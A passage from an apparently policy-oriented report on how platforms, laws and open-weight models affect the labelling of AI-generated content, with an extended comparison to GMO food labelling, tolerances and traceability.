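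Platforms failed to label some files partly for technical reasons. In March 2026 Google and OpenAI recorded the AI origin of their files in Content Credentials, while Meta used an older, unsigned metadata field. LinkedIn read only the credentials, so it recognised all the files from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta, according to IPTC's analysis of Indicator's results. Pinterest read both kinds of metadata but could not handle the more complex version of the credentials that Google used. LinkedIn and Pinterest, the two best platforms, each missed the files of one company out of three, so both scored 67%.

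Such errors are worse than the average suggests. A person who relied on LinkedIn's labels would have missed nearly every AI image from Meta, rather than a random third of all AI images, until somebody changed the software.

IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata, which would be a simple fix. Meta is on the steering committee of the body that runs Content Credentials, but Indicator found in March that Meta did not seem to add these credentials to files from its own AI website. In the September test, Meta's picture still had only the unsigned field. The device used for the upload also affected the results in Indicator's test, so a platform can have the right software on its website and still miss files uploaded from its phone app, or the reverse.

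Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally. The audits count visible labels, so they may underestimate how many labelled files platforms recognise. A platform could use this information to rank posts or choose its own training data, but viewers and outside dataset builders don't benefit from it.

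Platforms strip metadata partly as a side effect of compressing uploads, but TikTok's downloads suggest that they could write it back into the file. Whether the other platforms do so depends on whether they think it is worth the effort.

Platforms have so far had little reason to prioritise labelling AI content. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Labels bring in no revenue, and AI content can be very popular. Four of the 30 most viewed TikTok videos in the first collection by Stanusch and colleagues were AI-generated, each with 33 million to 64 million views. Rednote is an exception because of its business model.

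It is less clear that labels cost platforms money. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which people engaged less with labelled posts, but AI Forensics found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok. Platforms may put little effort into labelling simply because it doesn't benefit them.

Platforms also don't have to publish how well they label. The DSA requires them to report moderation decisions to a public database, but users can't filter it for labels for the four platforms in the study. Instagram tags decisions about synthetic media, but 99.97% of those between January 2025 and September 2026 were removals or demotions. Regulators who want to know a platform's labelling rate have to demand the data or rely on audits like these. From January 2027, California's platform duty will at least give platforms a legal reason to do better.

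### YouTube's detection system

Reading metadata more reliably would not help with files that have none, so YouTube has added a classifier to its other methods. MacRumors' *YouTube Will Now Automatically Label AI Videos Even When Creators Don't* (2026) reported the announcement on 27 May.

YouTube still requires creators to declare realistic AI content. It now adds a label itself if a creator doesn't say whether they used AI and its system detects "significant photorealistic AI use", according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). The label appears directly below a long video or on top of a short one. For animated or otherwise unrealistic content, it appears only in the expanded description. In October, YouTube also announced labels for AI-generated music, according to The A.V. Club's *YouTube to start sticking labels on AI-generated music*.

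The new system may already have increased labelling. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of YouTube videos with labels rose sharply among those uploaded from July 2026 onwards, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from a growing supply of AI videos.

A creator who disagrees with a label on YouTube can usually remove it. According to YouTube's help page *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, the creator receives a notification and can answer "No" to the question about AI use. The creator can't remove the label if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools, contains Content Credentials or was labelled after a manual review. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose AI content risk a permanent label, removal of their videos or loss of their share of advertising income.

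This remedy is equally quick for honest and dishonest creators. It also rewards people for stripping metadata, because a fake video with its credentials intact gets a label that the uploader can't remove. If the uploader deletes the credentials first, YouTube may not notice the video at all, and if it does, the uploader can answer "No". The threat of penalties may restrain people who depend on their channel for a living, but not someone with a throwaway account.

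YouTube's classifier makes mistakes, so if its labels were harder to remove, honest creators would more often be stuck with false ones. YouTube's compromise makes sense for that reason, but it means the classifier works best on people who forgot to declare their AI use or didn't know they had to.

### Human-made work with an AI label

Platforms can mislabel files even without a classifier. When Instagram introduced its "Made with AI" label in 2024, it put the label on real photographs whose owners had made tiny edits. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024) reported that a photograph of Istanbul's Galata Tower was labelled because somebody had removed a speck of dust with Photoshop's AI tool. heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated* also reported that many AI images had no label.

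In the Galata Tower case, the metadata was probably accurate, since Photoshop had used AI. The mistake was to treat a record of one small edit as a description of the whole picture. Meta has since moved the notice for content that AI only modified into a menu that viewers have to open. This spares photographers a prominent label over a small edit, but it can also hide the notice when AI changed something important, such as who was standing next to a politician.

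A more recent case involved no visible label. In the summer of 2026, Kurzgesagt, a German channel that has published animated science videos since 2013, noticed strange fluctuations in its audience, and then a new video about microscopic predators had some of the worst figures in the channel's history. According to Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Mistakenly Penalizes Popular Science Channel Kurzgesagt For AI-Generated Slop*, YouTube confirmed that its software had mistaken the video for mass-produced AI content and restricted its reach.

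YouTube says that a disclosure label alone does not affect recommendations. That may still be true, because the penalty seems to have come from its measures against low-quality AI content. This made the error harder to discover and correct, because Kurzgesagt had no label to contest and learned the cause only by studying its figures and asking its contacts at YouTube. A small channel without such contacts might conclude that people had lost interest. Other channels have since complained of similar treatment.

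Nobody outside the companies knows how common false labels are. Indicator and the Maastricht and St. Gallen team uploaded only AI-generated files, so their tests could reveal missed labels but not false ones. The five labelled posts that the annotators had not recognised as synthetic might be convincing fakes or wrongly labelled human work. Auditors could find out more by also uploading their own photographs and videos, including some with small AI edits, and counting how many receive a label.

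## Unlabelled content from abroad and from open models

Platforms can only read marks that a generator has added, and two kinds of generator are especially hard for national laws to cover. One is a service that a company runs for customers in other countries. The other is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) so that anyone can download and run it.

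### ByteDance's video model at home and abroad

OCPL uses ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 to illustrate the problem of foreign services. People in China can use a VPN to reach the overseas version, which omits the visible label by default, and their videos then circulate on the Chinese internet. China's deep synthesis provisions apply only to services provided within China. The person who uploads the video must still declare that it is AI-generated, but if they don't, the platform has less evidence that it is.

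ByteDance describes the overseas product differently. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026), a post from the company's video-editing app, says CapCut puts visible labels and Content Credentials on AI-generated content. It adds that Seedance 2.0 has an invisible watermark, which helps the company identify videos even after people have altered or shared them elsewhere. CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5 and Dola Seedream 5.0* promises all three marks for newer models. When Rijsbosch and colleagues tested CapCut in September 2026, they found a visible label and valid credentials in both its files, although the video came from an older Seedance model.

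Both accounts could be correct, because ByteDance's model is available in more than one way. In CapCut, ByteDance controls the finished file. Developers can also use the model from their own software and do what they like with the video. *Seedance 2.0*, a guide for developers who use the model through the American company Cloudflare, lists a setting, off by default, that adds a "watermark" to the video. OCPL does not specify which overseas service it checked, but developer access would explain its finding. The setting probably controls only the visible label, so the videos may still have hidden marks.

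Developers inside China also seem able to turn off the watermark. The documentation for Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud service, includes a sample request to a server in Beijing for a video from an older Seedance model with the watermark turned off. This may be legal, since Chinese law lets providers supply files without a visible label under certain conditions. But the sample suggests that using an app or a developer's request affects whether a ByteDance video has a visible label at least as much as the country does.

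Fábrega and colleagues argue that providers have little commercial reason to mark content, because they may expect disclosure to discourage people from using their tools. CapCut is a partial counterexample, since it promised to mark content abroad months before the European duty began. In its post, CapCut describes the invisible watermark as a safeguard against the misuse of people's likenesses and intellectual property, so pressure from copyright owners may have prompted the promise. A smaller company that nobody threatens to sue would face less of that pressure.

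### What six jurisdictions require

A provider that wants to avoid marking AI-generated content has fewer large markets to choose from than it did two years ago. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, India amended its information technology rules in February, and Vietnam's AI law took effect in March.

| Jurisdiction | Who must label what | Since |
|---|---|---|
| China | Providers: hidden labels on all AI content and visible ones where it may mislead. Platforms and users also have duties | 1 September 2025 for the current rules |
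| EU | Providers: machine-readable marks in text, images, audio and video. Deployers: visible disclosure of deepfakes and some texts | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| California | Providers with over 1 million monthly users: hidden disclosures in images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 |
| India | Services that create realistic synthetic audio, images or video: visible or spoken labels and embedded metadata. Large social platforms: collect and check users' declarations | 20 February 2026 |
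| South Korea | Businesses offering generative AI: notice that output is AI-generated, with a clear label on realistic fakes | 22 January 2026 |
| Vietnam | Providers: machine-readable marks in audio, images and video. Deployers: visible disclosure where content may mislead | 1 March 2026, with at least a year's grace for older systems |

These laws are less uniform in practice than their dates make them look. South Korea, for example, decided not to impose fines for at least the first year. Its labelling duty falls on AI businesses, so a person who only posts a synthetic video has no duty under that law.

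Several of these laws claim some reach abroad. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the European Commission thinks posting a deepfake on the open internet may trigger the labelling duty even if the poster was not aiming at Europeans. But the Commission also thinks a provider should not come under the Act merely because its system's output reaches the EU through incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use. A foreign provider with no European customers can therefore leave its output unmarked, even if some of it eventually appears in European feeds. A foreign business that posts a deepfake may be breaking the law, but a European regulator would struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous account on another continent.

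### Chinese labels on Western platforms

When a foreign provider marks its content, the mark helps only if someone who receives the content can read it. The upload test of September 2026 included two Chinese generators besides CapCut. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded a picture and a video from Kling AI, which belongs to the video company Kuaishou, and a video from HappyHorse.

| File | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
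|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling AI video | No label | Label | No label | No label |
| Kling AI image | No label | No label | No label | Not tested |
| HappyHorse video | Label | Label | No label | Label |

The platforms labelled one of seven Kling AI uploads and three of four from HappyHorse. They labelled five of seven from CapCut, whose files contained Content Credentials.

According to the paper's appendix, all three files from Kling AI and HappyHorse had a visible label and the metadata entry "AIGC - Label 1". Rijsbosch and colleagues do not name the standard behind this entry, but it matches China's GB 45438-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). In that standard's AIGC metadata field, a Label value of 1 means that the content is AI-generated, 2 that it may be, and 3 that a platform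 suspects it is.

An ordinary metadata viewer displayed this entry. The public checking tool for Content Credentials returned "error" for all three files, the same result it gave for Luma's unmarked files. Someone using only that tool therefore can't distinguish a file labelled as Chinese law requires from an unmarked one.

Sorting all 59 uploads by the marks in the original files shows a similar pattern:

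| Marks in the original file | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Valid Content Credentials, with or without other marks | 28 of 38 (74%) |
| The AIGC field and a visible label | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Unsigned Western metadata (one image from Meta) | 2 of 3 |
| A visible label only (Luma) | 2 of 7 (29%) |

The platforms did little better with the Chinese metadata than with no metadata. This is weak evidence because the 11 uploads came from only three files. But Instagram and YouTube labelled HappyHorse's video and not Kling AI's, which suggests that they don't reliably read the AIGC field. They may have recognised the HappyHorse video another way, such as with a classifier. TikTok labelled both videos but not Kling AI's image, so it may read the field only in videos, or it may also have relied on something else.

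A foreign platform could easily read the Chinese label, but it can't distinguish a genuine label from a forged one until providers use the standard's reserved integrity fields in the same way. Unlike Content Credentials, the label is unsigned, and anyone can add it to a real photograph with an editing program. The platform could still show a cautious notice such as "labelled as AI-generated by its source".

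There appears to be no public project to translate between the two formats. A generator could write both into every file, much as IPTC recommends for the two Western kinds of metadata. A platform could also read the AIGC field when someone uploads a file, then record what it found in Content Credentials signed in its own name. The signature would show only that the platform had found the Chinese label, but the next reader could check that signature. TikTok already adds Content Credentials to downloads of files it has labelled, so it has most of the technology it would need.

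The European Code of Practice could push providers towards the first solution. The unsigned AIGC field would probably not satisfy the Code, which requires signed metadata that follows an established standard (Bontcheva et al.). The files do not show that Kling AI or HappyHorse was breaking European rules, because older systems were still in their grace period in September and the testers could detect hidden watermarks only from Google and OpenAI.

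The test did not cover uploads to Chinese platforms. If Douyin or Rednote cannot read Content Credentials, a properly marked picture from ChatGPT would reach Chinese viewers labelled, at best, as suspected rather than "confirmed" AI content. Someone could test this by uploading the same 17 files to Chinese platforms.

### What the rules ask of open-weight models

Open-weight models raise a different problem because people can use them to generate content without going through a company. Most marking happens outside the weights. For images, a separate program writes the metadata after the model has produced the image, and often adds the watermark then too. For text, the procedure that draws each word from the model's probabilities adds the watermark. A person who downloads the weights can run them with software that omits these steps, or delete a few lines from software that includes them.

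A developer can make a watermark harder to remove by building it into the model's weights. For example, the part of an image model that produces the final pixels can be trained to include the watermark in every picture, which leaves no separate step to switch off. But anyone with the weights can retrain that part or replace it with an unmarked one. Built-in marks would probably remain in a model's output unless users made an effort to remove them.

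According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, an early draft of the European Code suggested that open-weight models should have marks encoded in their weights during training, to help companies that build on these models. The final Code only encourages developers to add model-level watermarks and supply a detector before releasing a model. For open-source releases, it provides only for a warning in the documentation against removing marks.

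The Code also accepts that signed metadata works poorly on a home computer. A signature can be trusted only while its key stays secret, and a key shipped inside a downloadable program does not stay secret for long. Anyone who extracts it can sign whatever they like. Bontcheva and colleagues excuse signatories from protecting the key where local use makes that impossible. A signed file from such a program offers little more assurance than an unsigned one.

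Under European law, the duty to mark AI-generated content applies to AI systems rather than models, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* explains. An open-source licence does not exempt a system, according to the law firm William Fry. A company that turns a free image model into a paid app is therefore the provider and must mark the pictures. It may rely on a watermark built in by the model's developer, but it must show that the watermark works, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. If a private person runs the same model on their own computer, the developer has a duty only if what it released counts as a system, and the user may fall under the exemption for personal activity. If neither has a duty, the picture can lawfully have no mark or label.

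China's labelling measures also address providers of online services. A developer who runs a chatbot is such a provider, but one who only publishes the model's weights is not clearly covered. Anyone who posts synthetic content must declare it, whichever tool they used, so the rules do apply to home users once they post what they generate. This duty closes the gap in law, but enforcing it depends on someone noticing that an unmarked file is synthetic.

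From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit websites that offer source code or model weights for download from knowingly offering a generative AI system that fails to add the state's required disclosures. This could make marking the default in popular downloads, which would probably increase marking among people who never change the default. The rule can't stop someone from removing the marking step after downloading, and copies released before 2027 will remain in circulation.

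### How much content comes from open models

Nobody has a good count of how much synthetic content people make with models they run themselves. Most existing figures measure something broader.

The best-known estimate for images comes from Everypixel, which sells image tools. In August 2023 it calculated that about 80% of the roughly 15 billion AI images made by then came from Stable Diffusion, an open image model, or from services and apps based on it. That estimate is more than three years old and was extrapolated from partial data. The balance has almost certainly shifted since. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT users made more than 700 million images in about a week when it launched a new image generator in spring 2025. That is around 100 million a day, three times Everypixel's daily estimate for all generators combined.

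For text, OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many different models, reported in late 2025 that open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic. Its customers are mostly developers, who are much more likely than the average chatbot user to try open models.

Both figures include models that companies run on their servers for others. These companies can add marks and, in the EU, generally must. Labelling depends more on the share that people generate without a provider, which must be smaller. Running a good image or video model at home takes a powerful graphics card and some skill, while the large chatbots make pictures for free. A share below 10% for images seems plausible, but this is a guess. Download counts would not settle it, because a single download may produce anywhere from zero to a million pictures.

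The upload test doesn't help either, because all ten of its generators were services run by companies. Researchers could get a better estimate by using classifiers to trace a random sample of synthetic posts to families of models, although the classifiers' errors would affect the result.

### When there is no mark to find

When an unmarked picture looks real and its uploader lies about it, a platform can rely only on its classifier. OCPL cites research in which detectors trained on images from one model lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on newer, unfamiliar models, and lost more after the images were compressed. Commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but only 55% on genuine images that AI had partly changed.

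Open weights help people who build classifiers, because they can download the model and generate as many training examples as they need. But users can retrain the model or combine it with others, and each variant may leave slightly different traces. The European Code makes classifiers optional and lets developers restrict the results to verified experts.

Watermarking can make unmarked fakes harder to detect. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) found that audio detectors trained on watermarked fakes do worse on unmarked ones, though suitable retraining can fix this.

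### Are a few large providers enough?

Supporters of mandatory marking can point out that it can cover most synthetic content even if some generators do not comply. If a handful of companies make 90% of synthetic content and mark all of it, coverage is 90% even if small services and home users never mark anything. Regulators can find these companies, fine them and test their products. Most people use the most convenient tool and have no reason to avoid a mark.

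People who want to deceive others, however, do have a reason to choose an unmarked generator, and they can do so. They may end up using one even if they never think about marks. When CapCut launched Seedance 2.0, it restricted making videos from pictures or footage of real faces. Somebody who wants a fake video of a politician may therefore have to look for a tool with fewer safeguards, which is probably also less likely to mark its output.

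A hypothetical example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose that 35% of all content is synthetic and that 1% of that synthetic content is meant to deceive. People who make harmless content use marked generators 92% of the time, but deceivers use them only 30% of the time. As a best case for labels, assume also that every mark survives and that platforms recognise it.

| | All content | Unlabelled content |
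|---|---|---|
| Share that is synthetic | 35% | 4.4% |
| Share that is synthetic and deceptive | 0.35% | 0.36% |

The labels remove about 91% of synthetic content from the unlabelled pool. Yet an unlabelled item is just as likely to be a deceptive fake as a random item was before labelling, because the labels have mostly removed harmless pictures. If deceivers used marked generators as often as everyone else, the share of deceptive fakes among unlabelled items would fall to about 0.04%.

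Real deceivers probably fall somewhere between these cases. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a platform label or a visible disclosure on 58% of the AI-generated or computer-rendered posts in their sample. Among those found through searches on sensitive topics such as war and migration, the rate was 20% to 50%, depending on the platform. The lower rate may mean that misleading content comes from unmarked sources more often, but the makers could also have used a marked generator and removed the marks, or not disclosed how they made the content.

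The same study gives some reason for optimism, because a third of the deepfakes it found on sensitive topics had a platform label. Many people who post misleading content apparently don't look for an unmarked generator, or don't know that they need one. Marking by the largest providers can therefore catch much careless deception. It is much less likely to catch a propaganda office or a fraud ring, which can afford a graphics card and has to set up an unmarked model only once.

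## Genetically modified crops: a label for how something was made

Of the labels governments require on goods, the one for genetically modified food is the closest to a label for AI-generated content. It tells shoppers how developers made the crop, even when the food is otherwise identical. A genetically modified organism (GMO) is one whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, for example by adding a bacterial gene that makes maize poisonous to caterpillars. The EU's current labelling system has applied since 2004. In the United States, two modified crops spread far beyond where they were supposed to be, which shows how hard it is to separate modified crops from others once they have mixed.

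### The European paper trail

Two laws form the core of the European system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003) requires developers to get authorisation before selling a modified crop as food, and sellers to label food that contains the crop or comes from it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1830/2003* (2003) sets out the paperwork needed to support the label.

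Each authorised modification has a unique code, such as MON-04032-6 for a widely grown soybean that tolerates a weedkiller. When an importer sells a shipload of these beans, it must tell the buyer in writing that they contain GMOs and give the code. Every later seller must pass on the same information. If the cargo mixes several modified varieties for food, feed or processing, the seller can instead declare what the mixture is for and list all the codes. For five years after each sale, companies must be able to identify who supplied the product and who received it.

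The duty becomes lighter once a mill has crushed the beans. A refinery must tell a mayonnaise maker in writing that its oil comes from GMOs, but does not have to pass on the code. The mayonnaise maker must then state in the list of ingredients that the oil comes from genetically modified soya.

European rules require everyone who trades genetically modified soybeans to pass on the information that they are modified. China's AI labelling rules are closer to these rules than the EU's AI Act is, because the AI Act puts no such duty on platforms.

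The food label has a large exemption, though. The rule covers food produced "from" a GMO but not "with" one, so meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate modified feed need no label. Most of the soya that Europe imports becomes animal feed, and the label on the final product doesn't mention it. The AI Act similarly exempts spelling corrections and other standard editing. In both cases, something without a label may still have been made using the technology.

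### What a laboratory can and cannot check

A developer applying for authorisation must supply samples and a method for detecting the modification. The EU's reference laboratory then tests and validates the method. National inspectors can use a central register of DNA sequences and reference material, which also covers some crops the EU has not authorised. The usual test copies a short, distinctive stretch of the inserted DNA until there is enough to measure.

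This test has an advantage over a watermark detector because the inserted DNA is what gives the crop its useful trait. A farmer can't remove the bacterial gene and still have maize that kills caterpillars, but a picture is just as useful to a deceiver without its watermark. The test is also better supported by independent evidence than watermark detectors, which providers mostly test themselves.

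Refining removes nearly all the DNA and protein from soybean oil, so a laboratory usually has nothing left to test. Sellers must still label the oil if it comes from genetically modified soybeans. In the preamble to the food regulation, the European Parliament and Council explain that labelling should apply whether or not DNA or protein from the modification is detectable, because most consumers in numerous surveys wanted it and because unlabelled food could mislead them about how it was made.

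The label on a bottle of oil therefore depends on documents alone. Inspectors can still test the beans before they reach the mill and compare quantities along the chain. Suppose soybeans yield about a fifth of their weight in oil and a refinery sells 1,000 tonnes of oil as unmodified. It would need about 5,000 tonnes of unmodified beans. If its invoices show only 3,000 tonnes, about 400 tonnes of the oil must have come from somewhere else. The refinery could forge invoices, as food fraudsters have done, but the forgeries would have to match the records of the companies that supposedly sold the beans.

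A website that claims to publish only human writing can publish ten times as many articles without leaving a suspicious invoice.

### The 0.9% tolerance

Even careful traders can't keep modified and unmodified grain perfectly apart, because pollen drifts between fields and a few beans stay behind in a truck or silo. Article 12 of the food regulation therefore exempts food from labelling if GMO material makes up no more than 0.9% of the ingredient concerned. The exemption applies only if the presence is accidental or technically unavoidable, and sellers must be able to show inspectors what they did to avoid it.

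The limit applies to each ingredient, not to the whole food. Suppose a loaf contains 2% soya flour and 5% of that flour comes from modified beans. Only 0.1% of the loaf is modified, but the baker must label it because the flour is far above the limit. A baker who deliberately mixes in 0.5% modified flour must also label the loaf, even though the amount is below the limit.

The 0.9% figure is a limit on impurity, not the share of modified products that inspectors may overlook. Its nearest equivalent for AI is the synthetic share of the unlabelled pool. If 35% of all content is synthetic, sorters would have to recognise about 98.3% of the synthetic content to bring that share down to 0.9%. If losses were equal at each stage, coverage, survival and recognition would each have to reach about 99.4%. The American tolerance for accidental presence, 5% of each ingredient, would require about 97%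 at each stage. In the upload test of September 2026, platforms labelled only 65% of fresh, unedited files that had machine-readable marks.

### StarLink maize

StarLink was an insect-resistant maize sold by Aventis CropScience. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency allowed it only for animal feed and industrial uses, because its insecticidal protein broke down slowly in digestion and the agency couldn't rule out allergic reactions. The United States didn't yet require labels on modified food, so the case tests whether the grain trade could keep one kind of maize out of food, not how well a consumer label works.

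In September 2000 a laboratory working for a coalition of campaign groups found StarLink DNA in taco shells from an ordinary shop. Kraft recalled the shells within days, and the recalls eventually covered around 300 products.

Farmers had planted StarLink on about 350,000 acres that year, less than half a percent of US maize land. By March 2001, Aventis estimated that 430 million bushels of stored maize contained some StarLink, or about 4% of a year's harvest. Pollen had reached neighbouring fields and grain stores had pooled deliveries from many farms, so the amount of affected grain was roughly nine times the original amount of StarLink.

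The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith found that the StarLink episode lowered US maize prices by 6.8% for at least a year, which would mean a loss of more than $1 billion on one year's harvest. Another team put the loss to producers at between $26 million and $288 million. The difference shows how hard it is to separate the effect of one scare from everything else that moves grain prices. Aventis and its co-defendants agreed to pay $110 million to farmers who had not grown StarLink.

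Aventis gave up its permit in October 2000 and tried to buy back the crop, while mills and exporters began testing deliveries. Federal agencies did not withdraw their advice to test for StarLink until 2008, more than seven years after the recall.

### LibertyLink 601 rice

LibertyLink 601, a rice that tolerates a weedkiller, was never supposed to be on the market. Its developers grew it in American field trials between 1998 and 2001 and then dropped it. By 2006 it belonged to Bayer, which had bought Aventis CropScience.

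Early that year, an export customer of Riceland, a farmers' cooperative in Arkansas, found modified material in American rice. Riceland collected more samples, and at the end of July Bayer confirmed that they contained LibertyLink 601. The US government told the public on 18 August. The modified rice had gone unnoticed in the supply for an unknown time, possibly years.

The samples contained about six modified grains in every 10,000. At that level, a laboratory that tests 1,000 randomly chosen grains has a 55% chance of finding none, while one that tests 10,000 almost always finds at least one. In September, European rice millers reported traces in 33 of 162 samples, or 20%. This is the share of samples that contained any modified rice, not the share of rice that was modified.

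The amount was one fifteenth of the European tolerance of 0.9%, but that tolerance doesn't apply to crops the EU has never authorised. European authorities required tests and certificates for American long-grain rice, and exports to Europe collapsed. US regulators approved the rice for unrestricted growing in November 2006, but this did little to help farmers whose customers abroad still rejected it. Officials investigated for more than a year but could not establish how the rice had entered the commercial seed supply.

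Greenpeace commissioned an estimate of the worldwide cost, which came to between $741 million and $1.285 billion. Greenpeace campaigns against modified crops and had an interest in a high figure, but the lower end is plausible because Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay American rice farmers up to $750 million.

| | StarLink maize | LibertyLink 601 rice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status when found | Feed and industrial use only | Not approved anywhere for sale |
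| Who found it | Campaign groups, through a laboratory test | An export customer, through a laboratory test |
| Known spread | About 430 million bushels of stored maize | 33 of 162 samples tested by European millers |
| Settlement with farmers | $110 million | Up to $750 million |
| End of special testing | 2008, after more than seven years | 2010, when the EU lifted its emergency rules after nearly four years |

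In both cases, someone outside the developer and the government found the crop with a test that did not depend on honest paperwork. The people who relied on the paperwork didn't know it had failed. A picture from an unmarked generator can spread in the same way, but an outsider who suspects it has only a classifier, which is much less reliable than a DNA test. Unlabelled pictures would also be harder to remove. Mills could reject a contaminated truckload, and the previous year's maize was eventually eaten, but an unlabelled picture can stay online and be copied for decades.

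### What European controls reveal

European control data are of limited use for estimating how much modified food lacks its label. The EU's rapid alert system for food and feed exists to warn authorities about health risks. Its best-known GMO cases concern crops that the EU had not authorised, including an insect-resistant rice from China, a linseed from Canada that its developers had withdrawn years earlier, and LibertyLink 601. Selling an authorised soybean without the right label is normally a consumer-information offence and may never appear in the system, so a small number of alerts does not prove that labels are accurate.

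National inspections come closer to measuring how often labels are wrong, but inspectors tend to sample products and importers they have reason to suspect, so the share of failed tests can be higher than it would be for food generally. It can also be too low, because a test on refined oil or sugar may find nothing even when the label is false. The traceability regulation requires member states to carry out inspections, with laboratory tests where appropriate, but it doesn't set a number of samples or require them to publish an error rate.

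The data show that official tests can catch modified crops at the border and in shops, even at low levels, but not how often modified crops go undetected in European food as a whole. China's totals of removed posts have much the same limitation, although European inspectors have the advantage of being able to test a sample of grain to establish what is in it.

### What it costs to keep grain apart

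Traders who want unmodified grain pay to keep it separate, a practice known as identity preservation. They contract with farmers to grow particular seed, clean trucks and silos between loads, and test the grain when it changes hands. The added cost depends on the crop, how strict the limit on modified grain is, and how much of the surrounding harvest is modified.

In 2000, economists at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated that separate handling between the local grain store and the export port would add 22 cents a bushel for maize and 54 cents for soybeans. That is about $9 and $20 a tonne, or roughly 12% of what farmers received for each crop at the time. Any premiums paid to farmers would be extra. Costs today could be quite different, but these figures show that buyers who cared about separation could afford it, though it was too expensive for traders to provide for free.

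Enough buyers have cared to keep such chains going. In Germany, for example, dairies and egg producers can use a voluntary label that says they work without genetic engineering. It covers milk and eggs from animals whose feed met certain conditions, products that the compulsory label leaves out. Producers who use the voluntary label have to support the claim, and they have an interest in protecting it because a scandal could cost them the premium. A compulsory label for modified food gives many sellers the opposite incentive, because they would rather not print it.

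### Edited plants that a test may not recognise

Newer methods of changing plants pose a problem much closer to the one with AI text. Older genetic modification usually adds DNA from a species that can't crossbreed with the crop, which leaves a distinctive sequence. Of the newer methods, targeted mutagenesis changes the plant's own DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis inserts DNA from plants that breeders could have crossed with the crop. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) mentions low-gluten wheat, among other products.

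The resulting plant may have the same DNA as one that breeders or nature could produce. In that case, a laboratory that knows what to look for can find the sequence but can't tell how it got there. A network of European GMO laboratories reached this conclusion in 2023, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026).

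The regulation, adopted on 17 June 2026, splits these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, judged by limits on the number and type of changes. Plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide can't be in category 1. All other plants made with these techniques belong to category 2.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
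|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Official check that the plant meets the criteria | GMO authorisation |
| Label on seed | "NGT-1" and identification numbers | GMO label |
| Label on food | None specific to the technique | GMO label, with the option of naming all the intended traits |
| Paperwork after the seed is sold | No GMO traceability duty | GMO traceability rules |
| Organic farming | Prohibited, but accidental presence is not a breach | Prohibited |

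The new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, the existing GMO rules still apply to food from plants in either category.

A public database will list category 1 plants and the techniques used to make them, so that farmers and food companies can avoid them if they want to. The database works well for someone buying seed but is less useful to a miller buying wheat, because the law doesn't require the farmer to pass the information on, and a test may not show whether the wheat is category 1. The miller would need a contract with the farmer and records tracing the wheat back to the seed. Conventionally bred offspring of category 1 plants keep that status without another official check, so the number of varieties to track will probably grow.

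The main reason the European Parliament and Council give for exempting category 1 plants from the food label is that they are equivalent to conventional plants and pose comparable risks. Difficulty of enforcement was also part of the case for reform, but the EU still requires a label on refined oil from older GMOs, although no test can confirm that the label is correct. Some category 2 plants may also be impossible to distinguish from conventional ones. Their developers must still supply a detection method, but the EU can relax the performance requirements for it.

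The argument from equivalence does not apply to deceptive images. If a gene-edited wheat plant is the same as a conventionally bred one, a person who eats it has arguably lost nothing. But a synthetic picture of a flood most needs a label when it looks exactly like a photograph, because the viewer wants to know whether the flood happened. The argument is stronger for training data, at least for individual items, since a developer may not care whether a person or an AI wrote a sentence if it is equally useful either way.

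### The American label and refined food

In 2016, the US Congress passed a law requiring a national label for "bioengineered" food, and the label became fully mandatory in January 2022. The law covers food that "contains" modified genetic material, whereas the European rules also cover food that merely comes from a modified crop. The USDA interpreted "contains" to mean that the material must be detectable, so a sugar company could avoid the label by showing that its refining process removed all the modified genetic material a suitable test could find.

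On 31 October 2025 a federal appeals court rejected that interpretation. *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (Collins, 2025), the court's opinion, distinguishes whether a substance is present from whether a particular method can detect it. Every test has a limit below which it finds nothing. The department's rule also let a company validate its refining process once and then stop testing, unless the process changed significantly. As worded, the rule allowed the company to carry on even if a better test later found modified DNA in the same product.

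Anyone who defines "human-made" as "not flagged by today's AI detector" repeats the department's mistake. With a better detector, the same text could be classified differently.

Some refined oil may still be exempt from labeling after the ruling. Collins held that the department may set a minimum amount of modified material and could base it on what a test can detect, but that it had not used that power when it wrote the exemption. Begley (2026) reported in *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* that the government, in its brief to the lower court, called the error minor and argued that the department could adopt the same rule again on the correct legal basis. The government expected to finish a new rule by the end of 2026.

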